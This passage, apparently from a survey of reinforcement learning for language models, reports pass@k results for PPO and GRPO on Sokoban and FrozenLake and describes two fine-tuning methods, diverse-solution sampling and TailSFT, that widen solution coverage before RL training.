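| Game and method | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, before training | 20.7 | 76.6 |
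| Sokoban, PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| Sokoban, PPO with varied temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| Sokoban, GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| Sokoban, GRPO with varied temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 |
| FrozenLake, before training | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| FrozenLake, PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| FrozenLake, PPO with varied temperature | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| FrozenLake, GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| FrozenLake, GRPO with varied temperature | 67.3 | 81.2 |

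Varying the temperature improved both measures in every case, but coverage stayed below its level before training. The method recovered some of the coverage lost during reinforcement learning, but there is no evidence here that it solved problems the starting model could not.

### Widening coverage before reinforcement learning

Developers can also improve coverage before reinforcement learning starts. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for five solutions to each programming problem, one at a time, showing it its earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model on all the solutions, right or wrong, with only the problem as the prompt.

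Fine-tuning a model on its own solutions, sampled by asking for ones that differed from each other, raised pass@100 by 11 to 12.5 points on three benchmarks but lowered pass@1 by 2 to 6 points. Fine-tuning on the same number of independently drawn solutions changed pass@100 by only −3.4 to +1.8 points, so the gain came from asking for different solutions. The model trained on the differing solutions solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had failed in all 200 attempts. Since no checker or stronger model was involved, this suggests that sampling from a plain prompt can badly underestimate what a model can produce.

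*TailSFT* changes the supervised fine-tuning that often comes before reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already produces easily. TailSFT records the loss on each example at the start, and at each step it leaves out the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen furthest, so the updates go to examples the model still rarely produces.

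On OLMo-3 7B, pass@16 was up to 16.8 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on programming tasks and up to 3.1 points higher on maths. After both models had the same GRPO training, pass@1 was up to 3.9 points higher. Some benchmarks showed no gain. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, pass@16 before GRPO was 4.1 points higher but pass@1 was 1.7 points lower, so a developer choosing between the two models by single-sample accuracy would have picked the one with worse coverage.

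TailSFT also comes with a proof that, with the best possible filtering threshold, coverage is never worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is almost automatic, because a high enough threshold filters nothing out. The more informative result is that measuring progress from each example's starting probability does at least as well as stopping every example at the same fixed probability, and sometimes better. The proof assumes that the starting model already assigns the right relative probabilities to good responses, so the main danger is that fine-tuning will overwrite them.
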